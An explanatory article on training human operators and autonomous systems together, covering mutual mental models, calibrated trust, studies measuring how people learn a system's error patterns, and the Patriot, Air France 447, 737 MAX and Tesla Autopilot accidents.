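# Training People and Autonomous Systems Together, Including for Failures and Unusual Events

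## What does it mean to train people and autonomous systems together?

Training people and autonomous systems together is a form of team training in which at least one member of the team is a machine. Autonomous systems, such as search drones, self-driving cars and software agents that do office work, are machines that choose their own actions within some range of tasks and conditions. A person who works with such a system has to know what it does well, where it fails and how it behaves just before it fails. The system, in turn, needs some estimate of what the person knows, can do and will accept. Most of the research comes from human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), robotics, aviation, driving and the military, and much of it predates current AI.

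A fire service operator might search a burning warehouse with a drone. The drone picks its own route through the building and marks anything on its camera that looks like a person. The operator decides which rooms matter most, checks the marked images and sends in the rescuers. Together they are a human-autonomy team, which consists of one or more people and one or more autonomous systems with separate roles that depend on each other. They work by mixed initiative, meaning that either the person or the machine may start an action, take over control, hand it over or request input. The operator can take the controls at any time, and the drone can send her an unclear image and wait for her answer, or turn back on its own when its battery runs low.

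The drone's makers designed and tested it for clear air and light haze. That range of conditions is its design envelope, and thick smoke is outside it. When smoke fills a corridor, the team faces an off-nominal event, a term that also covers faults, such as a dead motor, and situations that are merely unusual. Suppose that in smoke the camera no longer picks up the edges and corners the drone uses to work out its position. For a few seconds before it loses its way, the drone repeatedly drifts and corrects itself. An operator who has seen this before takes over at the first wobble, but one who hasn't may think a draught is causing it. Worse, she may take the lack of marked images to mean that the corridor is empty.

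A mental model is a set of beliefs about how another party works, used to predict what it will do. The experienced operator's model of the drone includes the wobble. The drone's software can also have a model of the operator, in a more limited sense. It might include an estimate that she answers slowly while she is on the radio, or that she has never flown by hand in a narrow space. Together, these are called mutual mental models. Good ones make calibrated trust possible, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the current situation. The operator can then accept the drone's report of "nobody here" when a room is clear, but send a firefighter to check when it is smoky.

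### Who learns what

Training the person about the machine changes only the person. Its most direct form is calibration training, which tells or shows people a system's weaknesses so that they expect them. An instructor might describe the drone's trouble with smoke, or fly it into smoke while the trainee watches. How much the trainee must learn is disputed. Freeman and MacMillan (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Control of Robotic Systems*, objected to the usual demand that operators hold a robust model of the whole system, since hardly anyone can build a complete one for a complex machine in a fast-changing battle. They preferred a smaller target from earlier work on trust in decision aids, in which operators have a rough idea of which situations the system can tell apart and detailed knowledge of how it operates in the situations, perhaps few, that it recognises well. On this view, the drone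 operator can leave the vision software to the engineers, but she has to know how accurate it is in clear rooms and that it fails in smoke. Freeman and MacMillan based their argument on what people can realistically learn and did not test it.

Training the machine about the person changes only the software. For example, engineers could fit a model of operators' reaction times to recordings of past missions without an operator present. "Training" here can mean that a learning algorithm adjusts its own parameters or that engineers read the logs and rewrite a rule by hand.

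The two can also learn in the same exercises. Coordination training teaches a team to pass on the right information at the right time, so that the operator reports smoke before the drone reaches it and the drone reports a failing image before it loses the picture. In cross-training, the members swap roles to learn each other's tasks. In perturbation training, instructors disturb the conditions, for instance by cutting the video link halfway through a search, so that the team practises adapting. However, if the drone's software does not change during a shared exercise and nobody revises it afterwards, only the operator learns from it.

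Here, "mixed-initiative training" means training in which people and autonomous systems both practise acting, yielding, asking and taking over. The name is not settled, and the literature uses "mixed initiative" mainly for control and planning. Freeman and MacMillan took the term from a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on how people and software could command robots jointly. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) applies it to planning software that lets the user guide the search for a plan, choose among alternatives or step in when something goes wrong. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) uses it for interfaces through which either the person or the system can propose a new division of the work.

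Training people and autonomous systems together is narrower than joint training. A drill in which the drone only flies and the operator only watches is joint, but it doesn't rehearse handovers of control, which take skill. Freeman and MacMillan described a robotic force whose operators had to take manual control of robots after the robots' command unit was destroyed. Such an operator must know how to transfer control, steer the robot, and give control back, all while continuing other duties.

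### From human crews to human-autonomy teams

The idea that teammates need models of one another comes from research on all-human teams. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse presented an influential version of it in a 1993 chapter on decision making in expert teams. They argued that expert crews can often coordinate under time pressure while barely speaking because they have shared mental models, meaning that the members' knowledge of the equipment, the task and each other overlaps enough for each to anticipate what the others will need. If they are right, training can try to increase this overlap directly. Later experimenters had team members swap roles to see whether the overlap grew.

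The idea of a shared understanding fits less well when one teammate is a machine. Two firefighters see roughly the same corridor and reason about it in roughly the same way, but an autonomous system may have different sensors and reach its decisions in a way no person would, as the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) points out. An operator and a drone therefore may not have the same picture of a situation. Each needs a workable model of the other, which is why the later literature uses the term "mutual models".

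Four years earlier, in 2012, the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, had called for comprehensive training of human-autonomy teams. The Board took up the subject because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had brought prototype drones and ground robots into service before the armed forces had worked out how to use them or teach their use. It saw only one difference from training any other crew, which was that a machine's poor performance may call for new software instead of new tactics. The Board expected such training to reveal new top-level requirements or lead to changes in how the forces planned to use the machines, and perhaps to produce norms of behaviour that would help people and machines understand each other.

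It also held that training could begin before the machine was finished. A person could operate a stand-in, so that operators could practise early and work out how they wanted the real system to interact with them. Researchers use the same method in laboratory experiments called Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. The method works well for rehearsing requests and handovers but less well for studying failures, because the hidden person makes human mistakes unless someone scripts the machine's. For example, an operator who had trained only with a hidden pilot would never have seen the wobble.

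The 2012 task force wanted training techniques that "explicitly build trust". The 2016 study set a better target, since more trust in a drone with a blind spot is not always an improvement. The Defense Science Board wrote that operators must understand the machine's basic competence and know when it may be working outside its design assumptions. It added that people and systems "must train together" across many missions, threats, environments and operators.

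The 2016 study also gave a reason to train the machine. In many of the airline accidents of the 1990s that involved automation, the crew had one goal, such as staying on the glide slope during an approach, while the flight computer was carrying out another, such as a go-around. Better pilot training helps, but the Board thought that future systems might need more than a "one-sided approach", including software with some awareness of the operator's goals.

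A machine that keeps learning poses a further difficulty because its behaviour can drift from what its teammates expect. The Board suggested giving human teammates a record of the system's training and experience, much as a new unit learns what to expect of a soldier from their rank and service history. Alternatively, the team could rehearse missions together, so that the people and the machine each form expectations based on the other's current abilities. Providing a record takes fewer resources than rehearsing, but it informs only the people.

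Neither Board study set out what should happen in a training session. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) came closer. Its main concern was how to certify a system whose responses nobody can list in advance. Part of the answer was to put people and machine through varied scenarios that test the system's limits. These would include good and degraded communication links, and tasks that the system performs well or badly. Trainees would also watch it cope with missing, conflicting or wrong information. At first the exercise might run slowly, with important cues highlighted and the machine's behaviour explained. As trainees improved, they would get less help and more complex scenarios, a method that educators call scaffolding.

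Lyons and colleagues proposed that trainees learn their own task and how to cooperate, as in any team course, and also learn how the machine works: what it is for, how it senses its surroundings, how it carries out its tasks, how it makes decisions and how it divides work with people. They gave less attention to training the machine. They suggested that varied scenarios could also give the software material to learn from, and that a machine would have to judge how far to rely on a particular person to be a true partner. They cited research on human teams to support the proposal but ran no experiment of their own.

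### Why simulation seemed the only way

*Autonomous Horizons*, a study by the US Air Force's former chief scientist Greg Zacharias and three co-authors, made the most explicit case for two-sided training. Zacharias and colleagues asked for extensive training before deployment so that team members could develop mutual mental models "for nominal and compromised behavior", across a range of missions, adversaries and environments. The drone's behaviour is nominal in clear air and compromised in smoke, with a damaged rotor or under attack. They warned that without common practice, people have fewer chances to learn where they can and cannot trust a system.

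To decide how such training should work, Zacharias and colleagues used a review of team training by Desmond McEwan and colleagues (2017), which sorted 72 interventions from 51 studies into four formats. Zacharias and colleagues then considered which formats a machine could join.

| Format | What the team does | Result in the review | Open to a machine in 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom teaching | Hears about good team behaviour, such as clear communication | Ineffective | Not considered further |
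| Workshop | Discusses common goals and specific problems | Effective | No, it requires conversation |
| Simulation | Acts out specific scenarios with all members present | Effective | Yes |
| After-action review | Goes over its performance in real operations | Effective | No, it requires conversation |

Simulation was chosen by elimination. Lectures did not improve teamwork, and the machines of the time lacked the language skills for a workshop or a review, which left simulation as the only feasible means "at least for the near future". Two of these steps are weaker than they look. The evidence on lectures concerned lessons in teamwork, so it does not show that telling an operator about smoke is useless. A review is also still possible when the machine cannot talk, because the operator and an engineer can replay the drone's log, agree on what went wrong and change the software. This changes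 both the operator and the drone, even though the drone takes no part in the discussion.

Zacharias and colleagues saw two simulation traditions to combine. Military trainers had used simulators since the Link Trainer of 1929, which taught pilots to fly on instruments, and by the 2010s their networks could mix real crews with thousands of computer-generated vehicles. AI developers trained game-playing programs by having them compete against copies of themselves, and ran self-driving software for millions of virtual hours among simulated cars and pedestrians. Military trainers could add simulated autonomous systems to their exercises, where people would learn about them at a human pace. Or developers could add simulated people to their virtual worlds, where the software would learn about people far faster than real time, provided that the simulated people behaved enough like real ones.

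Each of these methods trains one side, either the person with a stand-in for the machine or the machine with a stand-in for the person. Errors in the operator's model of the software, or in the software's model of the operator, can be found only when the actual software and an actual operator work together in the same run. Zacharias and colleagues came nearest to this in their advice on evaluation, which called for people to work with the real technology wherever it was mature enough. They wanted the trials to include stale data, work beyond the system's competence, unexpected events, and disagreements between person and machine.

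Two years later, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory by a committee of human-factors specialists, still listed weak natural-language processing among the open problems of team training. It listed machines' lack of basic teamwork concepts as a separate problem and recommended concentrating on the task itself until that improved. The committee also considered it an open question whether methods that work for human teams suit human-machine teams at all.

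Language models, the technology behind today's AI assistants, have since removed the obstacle in the form the 2019 argument relied on. A current model can follow a discussion of goals, answer questions about a mission log and ask its own. A drone team with such a model aboard can therefore hold a workshop or a review, so the argument for using only simulation, which depended on ruling out the alternatives, no longer holds.

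Besides conversation, those formats need an accurate account of the machine's reasoning and lessons that last. Suppose the operator asks in a review why the drone turned left. If one program flies the drone and a separate language model generates the answer, that answer may be a plausible reconstruction from the log rather than a record of the cause. In 2016 the Defense Science Board asked for something stricter, an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind a machine's decisions. A firefighter who agrees in a review to call out smoke earlier will probably try to do so on the next job. A language model can just as readily generate a statement of agreement, but the drone will fly differently only if the agreed change reaches the software that controls it, through stored instructions, retraining or an engineer's change. The Board noted this exception in 2012, and fluent speech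 makes it easier to overlook.

Unlike discussion, simulation can show an operator the wobble safely and as often as she needs. For a similar reason, the National Academies committee wanted teams to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI, so that they could keep working when the system failed. The 51 studies dealt with teams of people, so they give a reason to try workshops and reviews with a machine that can talk, but they don't show how much such a team would gain.

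## What should each side know about the other, and how is it measured?

Whatever the training format, someone has to decide what the operator should know about the drone by the end, and what information the drone's software should hold about the operator. A 1993 chapter by Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that each team member has up to four mental models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates and how the team interacts. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a review by Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), describes this proposal. An autonomous system belongs in several of these models because it is equipment with its own faults and also fills a role in the team. A useful model of the system, or of the person working with it, has five parts.

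| Part of the model | What the operator should know about the drone | What the drone's software should estimate about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence by condition | Finds people reliably in clear air, poorly in smoke | Reads unclear images well, has never flown by hand in a narrow space |
| Predictability | Always turns back at the same battery level, but makes scattered errors in smoke | Answers within seconds, except while on the radio |
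| Current goal | Searching, or flying home to recharge | Looking for casualties, or clearing a route for the crew |
| Authority | Which rooms it may enter without asking | Which decisions she can make without the incident commander |
| Signs of approaching failure | Repeated drift and correction | Late replies and unanswered requests |

Competence and predictability are separate. If a drone never recognises a person under a blanket, an operator who knows this can easily work around it. A drone that misses a few people for no visible reason is harder to work with, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall.

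The partner's goal can change from minute to minute, so no course can teach it in advance. Andrews and colleagues reserve "mental model" for lasting knowledge and use "situation awareness" for knowledge of the present. The operator's knowledge that the drone has just turned round is part of her situation awareness, and her mental model lets her infer from the turn that its battery is low.

Mistakes about authority and access can cause harm even when nothing breaks down. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a research workshop proposal (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), gives an example involving a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. A programmer may believe that the agent cannot read files listed in a project's ".gitignore", which tells version-control software what to skip. If the belief is wrong, confidential data may go to the outside company that provides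 the agent.

### What it is worth to know one condition

Suppose the drone reports whether each room has anyone in it. Its reports are right in 95% of clear-air cases and 55% of smoke cases, and 20% of all cases involve smoke. An operator who ignores the reports and judges from the raw video is right in 75% of cases, with or without smoke.

The drone's average accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%. An operator who knows only this average sees that it beats her own 75%, so she always relies on the drone and the team scores 87%. If she also knows that the drone is less accurate in smoke, she relies on it in clear air and takes over in smoke, and the same team scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%.

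The four-point gain is the share of smoky cases multiplied by the operator's advantage over the drone in them (0.2 × 20). To decide whether to take over, she therefore needs to know her own accuracy in smoke. If smoke cut it to 50%, taking over would give the team a score of 86%, less than if she left the drone alone.

She also has to judge correctly when to take over. If she takes over in light haze, which the drone handles well, each takeover lowers the team's accuracy as much as a takeover in smoke raises it. Once she needlessly takes over in a quarter of the clear-air cases, the team is back at 87%. More detailed knowledge would help more. If she could recognise every wrong report, and were still right in 75% of those cases, the team would reach almost 97%.

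### Accurate, or merely alike

Researchers score the mental models of human teams mainly by similarity, the share of questions that two members answer alike, and accuracy, the share they answer correctly. Good evidence links similarity to performance. In a field study of 71 military combat teams, described by Andrews and colleagues, teams whose members had more similar knowledge of the task and of each other performed better. Some theorists leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model, but Nancy Cooke, who developed many of the measures, pointed out that "all team members could have similar knowledge and they could all be wrong."

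Similarity is enough where any convention will do, such as passing on the right in a corridor, but a person's beliefs about a machine also need to be accurate. Andrews and colleagues note that much of a machine's behaviour is fixed, so there is a correct set of expectations for the person to learn. Suppose the drone's software assigns the same confidence to "nobody here" in smoke as in clear air. An operator who adopts that confidence has a model identical to the drone's, and her team scores 87%. In the team that scores 91%, the operator's estimate of the drone's reliability differs from the drone's own.

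An experiment can easily miss this difference. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) asked 90 people online to decide whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from a mission computer. They measured shared understanding by how often a participant's first judgement matched the computer's. Agreement was mostly between 60% and 85% for participants who saw only charts of the planned landing, and mostly between 80% and 95% for those who also saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle. However, the researchers acknowledged that they had scripted the computer to be right every time, so agreeing with it was the same as being right.

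*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), by the same researchers, adds a second study of 90 people. The computer was right in only 60% of cases and failed under one condition that the researchers kept secret. Background information given before the advice helped people work out where the computer failed. This is better evidence of an accurate mental model, because a participant who always agreed with the computer would have been wrong in 40% of cases.

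### Which patterns of error can people learn?

Nobody told those participants what the hidden condition was, and operators often have to discover a system's weaknesses the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested which weaknesses people can discover. They used the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

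Their participants, hired through an online marketplace, played a game set on an assembly line. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended whether to judge each object defective. The player could accept the advice or press a "compute" button that gave the correct answer. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that players couldn't learn to inspect the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

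Bansal and colleagues hired 25 people for each version of the game. They varied how many features each object had, how strictly Marvin's errors followed a pattern, and how simple that pattern was. With the simple pattern, Marvin failed on objects with one pair of features, such as red squares. With the complex pattern, it failed on objects with either of two pairs, such as red squares and small circles.

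Players scored higher with the simple pattern than with the complex one, and their scores generally fell as the objects gained features. Even a simple pattern took time to learn. One player's Marvin failed on all small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She realised that colour was irrelevant only after more mistakes on both, and made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

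How strictly the errors followed the pattern mattered most. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the pattern, the share of players choosing the best action rose steadily, even if Marvin got some of those objects right. When it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of the others, the share stayed near 50%. The payoffs may partly explain this. Even a player who had learned that pattern perfectly would have gained only 1 cent a round on average by accepting advice on the other objects, so players had little reason to trust Marvin.

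The drone also makes errors on both sides of its boundary, in 45% of smoky cases and 5% of clear ones. Smoke is a single, obvious feature, which should help, but an operator might still have to watch many flights to distinguish the effect of smoke from bad luck. She would also get less feedback than the players, who learned the result of every decision immediately. Even the players' results may overstate how well people learn, because Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, and some of the people dropped may have tried and failed. What the players learned was also specific to one version of Marvin, and an update could have made it wrong.

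Later work has not settled how far these results extend to current AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people could use an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and people used it less when they saw more errors. They were responding to something like the tool's overall record, comparable to the drone's 87%. The experiment did not establish whether they could also have learned a pattern in the errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) still described research comparing error patterns as scarce.

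### Measuring a model nobody can see

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they have to infer it from what people do or what people report about their own thinking.

The most direct test is to ask for a prediction. Kelly et al. (2023) had people predict how accurate an AI would be over rounds of 12 trivia questions, and paid them more the closer they came. Prediction tests are objective, but a badly chosen question can miss the knowledge that matters. Suppose an examiner asks the two drone operators, room by room, whether the drone's report will be right. The operator who knows only the drone's average accuracy always answers yes, and so should the one who knows it is less accurate in smoke, because even there it is right slightly more often than not. Both score 87%, although their teams' scores differ by four points.

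Asking the two operators for a probability distinguishes them. The first says 87% every time and the second says 95% or 55%, which gives average squared errors of about 0.113 and 0.088 (lower is better). The examiner could also watch who takes over in smoke. This behaviour is close to what training is meant to produce, but it has causes besides the operator's knowledge. An operator may leave a drone in control because she is tired or busy, or because her employer discourages manual flying.

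Concept-relatedness ratings are meant to measure how a person's knowledge is organized. The operator rates how closely pairs of ideas are related, such as "smoke" and "lost position", and software turns the ratings into a network. Researchers can compare the network with a teammate's to measure similarity, or with an expert's to measure accuracy. The ratings do not show whether the operator could use the knowledge in the few seconds after the first wobble. They also cover only the concepts on the researcher's list, so if the researcher doesn't know about the wobble, the ratings will miss what the operator knows about it.

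Questionnaires are the cheapest method, and work well for factual questions such as how fast the drone can fly. In many, people instead report whether they feel that they and the system understand each other. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2018 study of people working with animated characters, which measured shared understanding only in this way. These answers measure confidence, and an operator can be confident but wrong. The questions can also change the mental model they are meant to measure. For example, asking people how trustworthy a system is can make them more suspicious of it.

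Some tests measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation and asking the operator what is happening. A wrong answer may come from a poor model of the drone or from a moment's inattention. For teams that talk as they work, *Are you with me?* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2026) proposes looking for mismatches in the dialogue, since experts who code a session afterwards cannot follow coordination as it happens.

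Engineers can test the software's model of the operator by comparing its estimate of her reply time with her actual reply times. But when Andrews and colleagues reviewed the field in 2022, they knew of no study that had measured both the human and the AI members of a team. Studies of the human side alone are also hard to compare. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 of them and found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models.

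### A test with speech translation

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) presents a behavioural test for a system whose output is more than a yes or no. The 45 participants listened to short French passages and saw a machine translation of each sentence. They could keep the machine translation or request a professional one. A separate AI model then answered a question using the resulting text, so participants' general knowledge could not help.

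A correct answer earned up to 12 points, with a share deducted for each sentence retranslated (3 points per sentence in a four-sentence passage). A wrong answer lost 6 points. The best strategy was to retranslate only the sentence with the damaging error, which required knowing where the system tends to fail. The researchers measured this knowledge by "regret", the gap between the best possible score and the actual one.

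Over 16 passages, 11 of which contained a damaging error, regret fell among people with intermediate or fluent French. It rose among those with only basic French, who requested more and more translations to be safe. People quickly learned to distrust sentences that sounded incomplete or unnatural, and passages with unclear audio. They had the most trouble learning that the system handled science better than sport. Topic is the closest equivalent to smoke here, because it affects reliability without necessarily changing the output in a way people can see. The interface never labelled the topic, and Han and colleagues suspect that participants did not notice it.

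The study also shows how a team can improve while the person's understanding of the system does not. One group saw likely errors highlighted, and another saw a transcript of the French.

| Help given | Correct answers | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| Transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People with highlights got the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because they often requested a new translation of anything highlighted. An evaluator who looked only at correct answers would have concluded that they understood the system best. The highlights were better than a real user could expect, because the software that produced them could use a correct English version.

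The case for transcripts is weaker because each group had only 15 people, and fluent speakers averaged 54 points with transcripts and 71 without. The scoring method, which deducts points when people use help they did not need, is more important than the particular translation system. A drone exercise could similarly deduct points for every unnecessary takeover.

### Models of models

Each side's model of the other can include what the other knows about it. Suppose an operator knows that her drone fails in smoke. If the drone's software estimates that she knows this, it can skip the warning and keep the radio free. She then has to know that it skips warnings it rates as unnecessary, or she may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. The software could also estimate whether she knows that, and so on. Zacharias and colleagues included a diagram of this "infinite regression".

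Another layer is worth building only if it would change what somebody does. The operator's knowledge of the skipped warnings passes this test, because without it she might not send a firefighter to check the room. It is hard to think of an action that would depend on the next layer. A fixed rule can remove several layers at once. If the drone always announces smoke, neither side has to work out what the other knows about the warnings.

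According to Andrews and colleagues, many systems contain no explicit model of a person. Their engineers study users during design and then write fixed rules. When a system does have a model, it is usually simple and treats everyone alike. One program estimated how busy a person was from how well they kept up a secondary task, and used the estimate to decide when to exchange information. Newer algorithms can learn an individual's habits, but a drone may need only an estimate of workload to choose a good moment to ask a question.

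### Does a machine have a mental model?

One objection is that it is a mistake to say a drone has a mental model or to call it a teammate. Psychologists developed the idea of a mental model to explain human thought, and a drone has only stored numbers and rules. The word "teammate" suggests even more, since some theories of teamwork require members to be committed to a shared goal and to telling each other about important events. A drone has no commitments, and nobody can hold it responsible for a missed casualty.

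The usual reply defines a model by what it does. For Andrews and colleagues, a model is any expectation about the environment or a teammate that lets a system act usefully in advance. By that standard, the drone has a model of the operator if it delays a question because its software estimates that she is busy. Engineers can check this by removing the estimate and seeing whether the timing changes. Similarly, "team" can mean only that the roles are interdependent.

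This reply is adequate for designing and testing a system, but it does not justify everything the words suggest. Andrews and colleagues themselves criticise robotics research that calls a data structure inside a robot a "shared mental model" without checking whether the person has the same knowledge. The objection is also right about a risk in training. In the 2018 study of animated characters, a humanlike appearance led people to expect humanlike behaviour. A trainee who hears the drone described as a teammate may likewise expect it to call for help when it is lost, but it will do so only if engineers have built it to detect and report that it is lost.

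## What has gone wrong when operators did not know a system's limits?

Mistaken expectations of machines have contributed to fatal accidents in air defence, aviation and driving. The machines in the four best-known cases were less flexible than the search drone, but each acted by itself within some range of conditions, and people were supposed to step in when it went wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns

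During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing all three airmen aboard. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) blamed the Army's reliance on the system's automatic mode and the way it prepared crews to supervise that mode.

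Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are much easier to mistake for one another, and the automatic mode could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. In its 1984 guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

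During the Gulf War of 1991, crews began using automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each engagement by hand. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns. The Army came to trust the system, then cut training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

The Army's board of inquiry later criticised the training for its "rote drills". Crews practised fixed procedures and qualified for duty by performing them correctly. They had little practice in solving problems or doubting the system's output. Hawley argued that this made the crews brittle in the same way as the software, which worked only in situations its designers had anticipated.

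In the first shootdown, Patriot classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered units to put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18 instead. The director either had not known that the order would trigger a launch or had forgotten under pressure.

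Hawley recommended longer, hands-on training with "tough cases", so that crews would learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's identifications. But by 2017 it had not made the courses much longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but by his account the board's criticism of the drills matched his own.

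### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot, which needs reliable airspeed data, disconnected. The flight-control software also turned off the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

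Authorities had known that the airspeed probes could ice up but had not made airlines replace them, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Nobody had trained the co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. Investigators found that the failure left the co-pilots "completely surprised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012).

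The stall alarm warned the crew, at one point sounding for 54 seconds without a break (*AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2011), but the instruments did not properly display the angle at which the wings were meeting the air. The alarm was also misleading because the computers silenced it when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. It could therefore stop while the aircraft was deeply stalled and start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

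France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, issued ten recommendations in July 2011, three of them on training. Its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) added more than two dozen. *Expect the Unexpected* (Werfelman, 2012) described the bureau's call to prepare crews for "unusual and unexpected" events. The BEA also found that the failure messages appeared one after another, and that the crew could not work out from them that the probes were blocked or which procedure to use. It therefore asked Europe's aviation regulator to study a dedicated warning.

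### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS also made the aircraft handle enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training to switch. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the wings' angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them.

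On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Pilots could reverse each push with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they let go. The crew reversed it more than 20 times in about six minutes. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer without telling him how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, the force needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard.

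The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, shows that the pilots had learned nothing about MCAS. Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave it out of the manual, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that pilots already had a procedure for a tail surface that moved by itself, in which they turned off its motor with two cutout switches.

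However, the symptoms did not clearly point to that procedure. The faulty sensor triggered a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, as well as messages that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Another alert should have shown that the two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display. The tail surface also stopped moving when the pilots corrected it and then started again, whereas it would have moved continuously in the failure they had learned to recognise.

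Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would start to correct the problem within about three seconds. It checked the assessment by having pilots in a simulator respond to the tail surface moving by itself. The tests did not simulate the faulty sensor or the other alerts it would set off, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. These pilots therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the Lion Air crew.

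On the aircraft's previous flight, a different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault. They used the cutout switches only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations of MCAS, then flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. Their captain reported the instrument disagreements but not the shaking control column or that the crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

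On 7 November 2018, the FAA revised the flight manual to describe the symptoms of a faulty sensor and tell pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019, the same type of fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. According to preliminary findings, the crew discussed the switches and used them. But MCAS had already left the aircraft pointing down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column, and they could not correct the tail surface by hand. Judging by the flight data, the motor was on again shortly before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

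KNKT recommended that Boeing redesign MCAS, enable the missing alert and change procedures and training. According to AirlineRatings, KNKT wanted a design suited to "a larger population of flight-rated pilots". The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers examine how pilots respond when a fault sets off several alerts at once, then improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.

### Cars with driver assistance

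Driver assistance can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road and take over when necessary. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot steered out of its lane near Mountain View, California, accelerated and hit a barrier where the motorway divided. The driver died. In its 2020 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the limitations of Autopilot and a driver who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla's method of checking whether drivers were paying attention was ineffective.

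Tesla's manual told drivers to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel. The driver had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier before, and data from earlier drives showed him correcting it there. In the last seconds before the crash, the car gave him no collision warning, and he neither braked nor steered away. He knew how the car behaved at that spot, but this knowledge could not help him while he was not looking.

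The NTSB mainly recommended that manufacturers change these systems to prevent drivers from using them outside the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. Unlike an airline pilot, a driver can usually start using such a system without taking a course.

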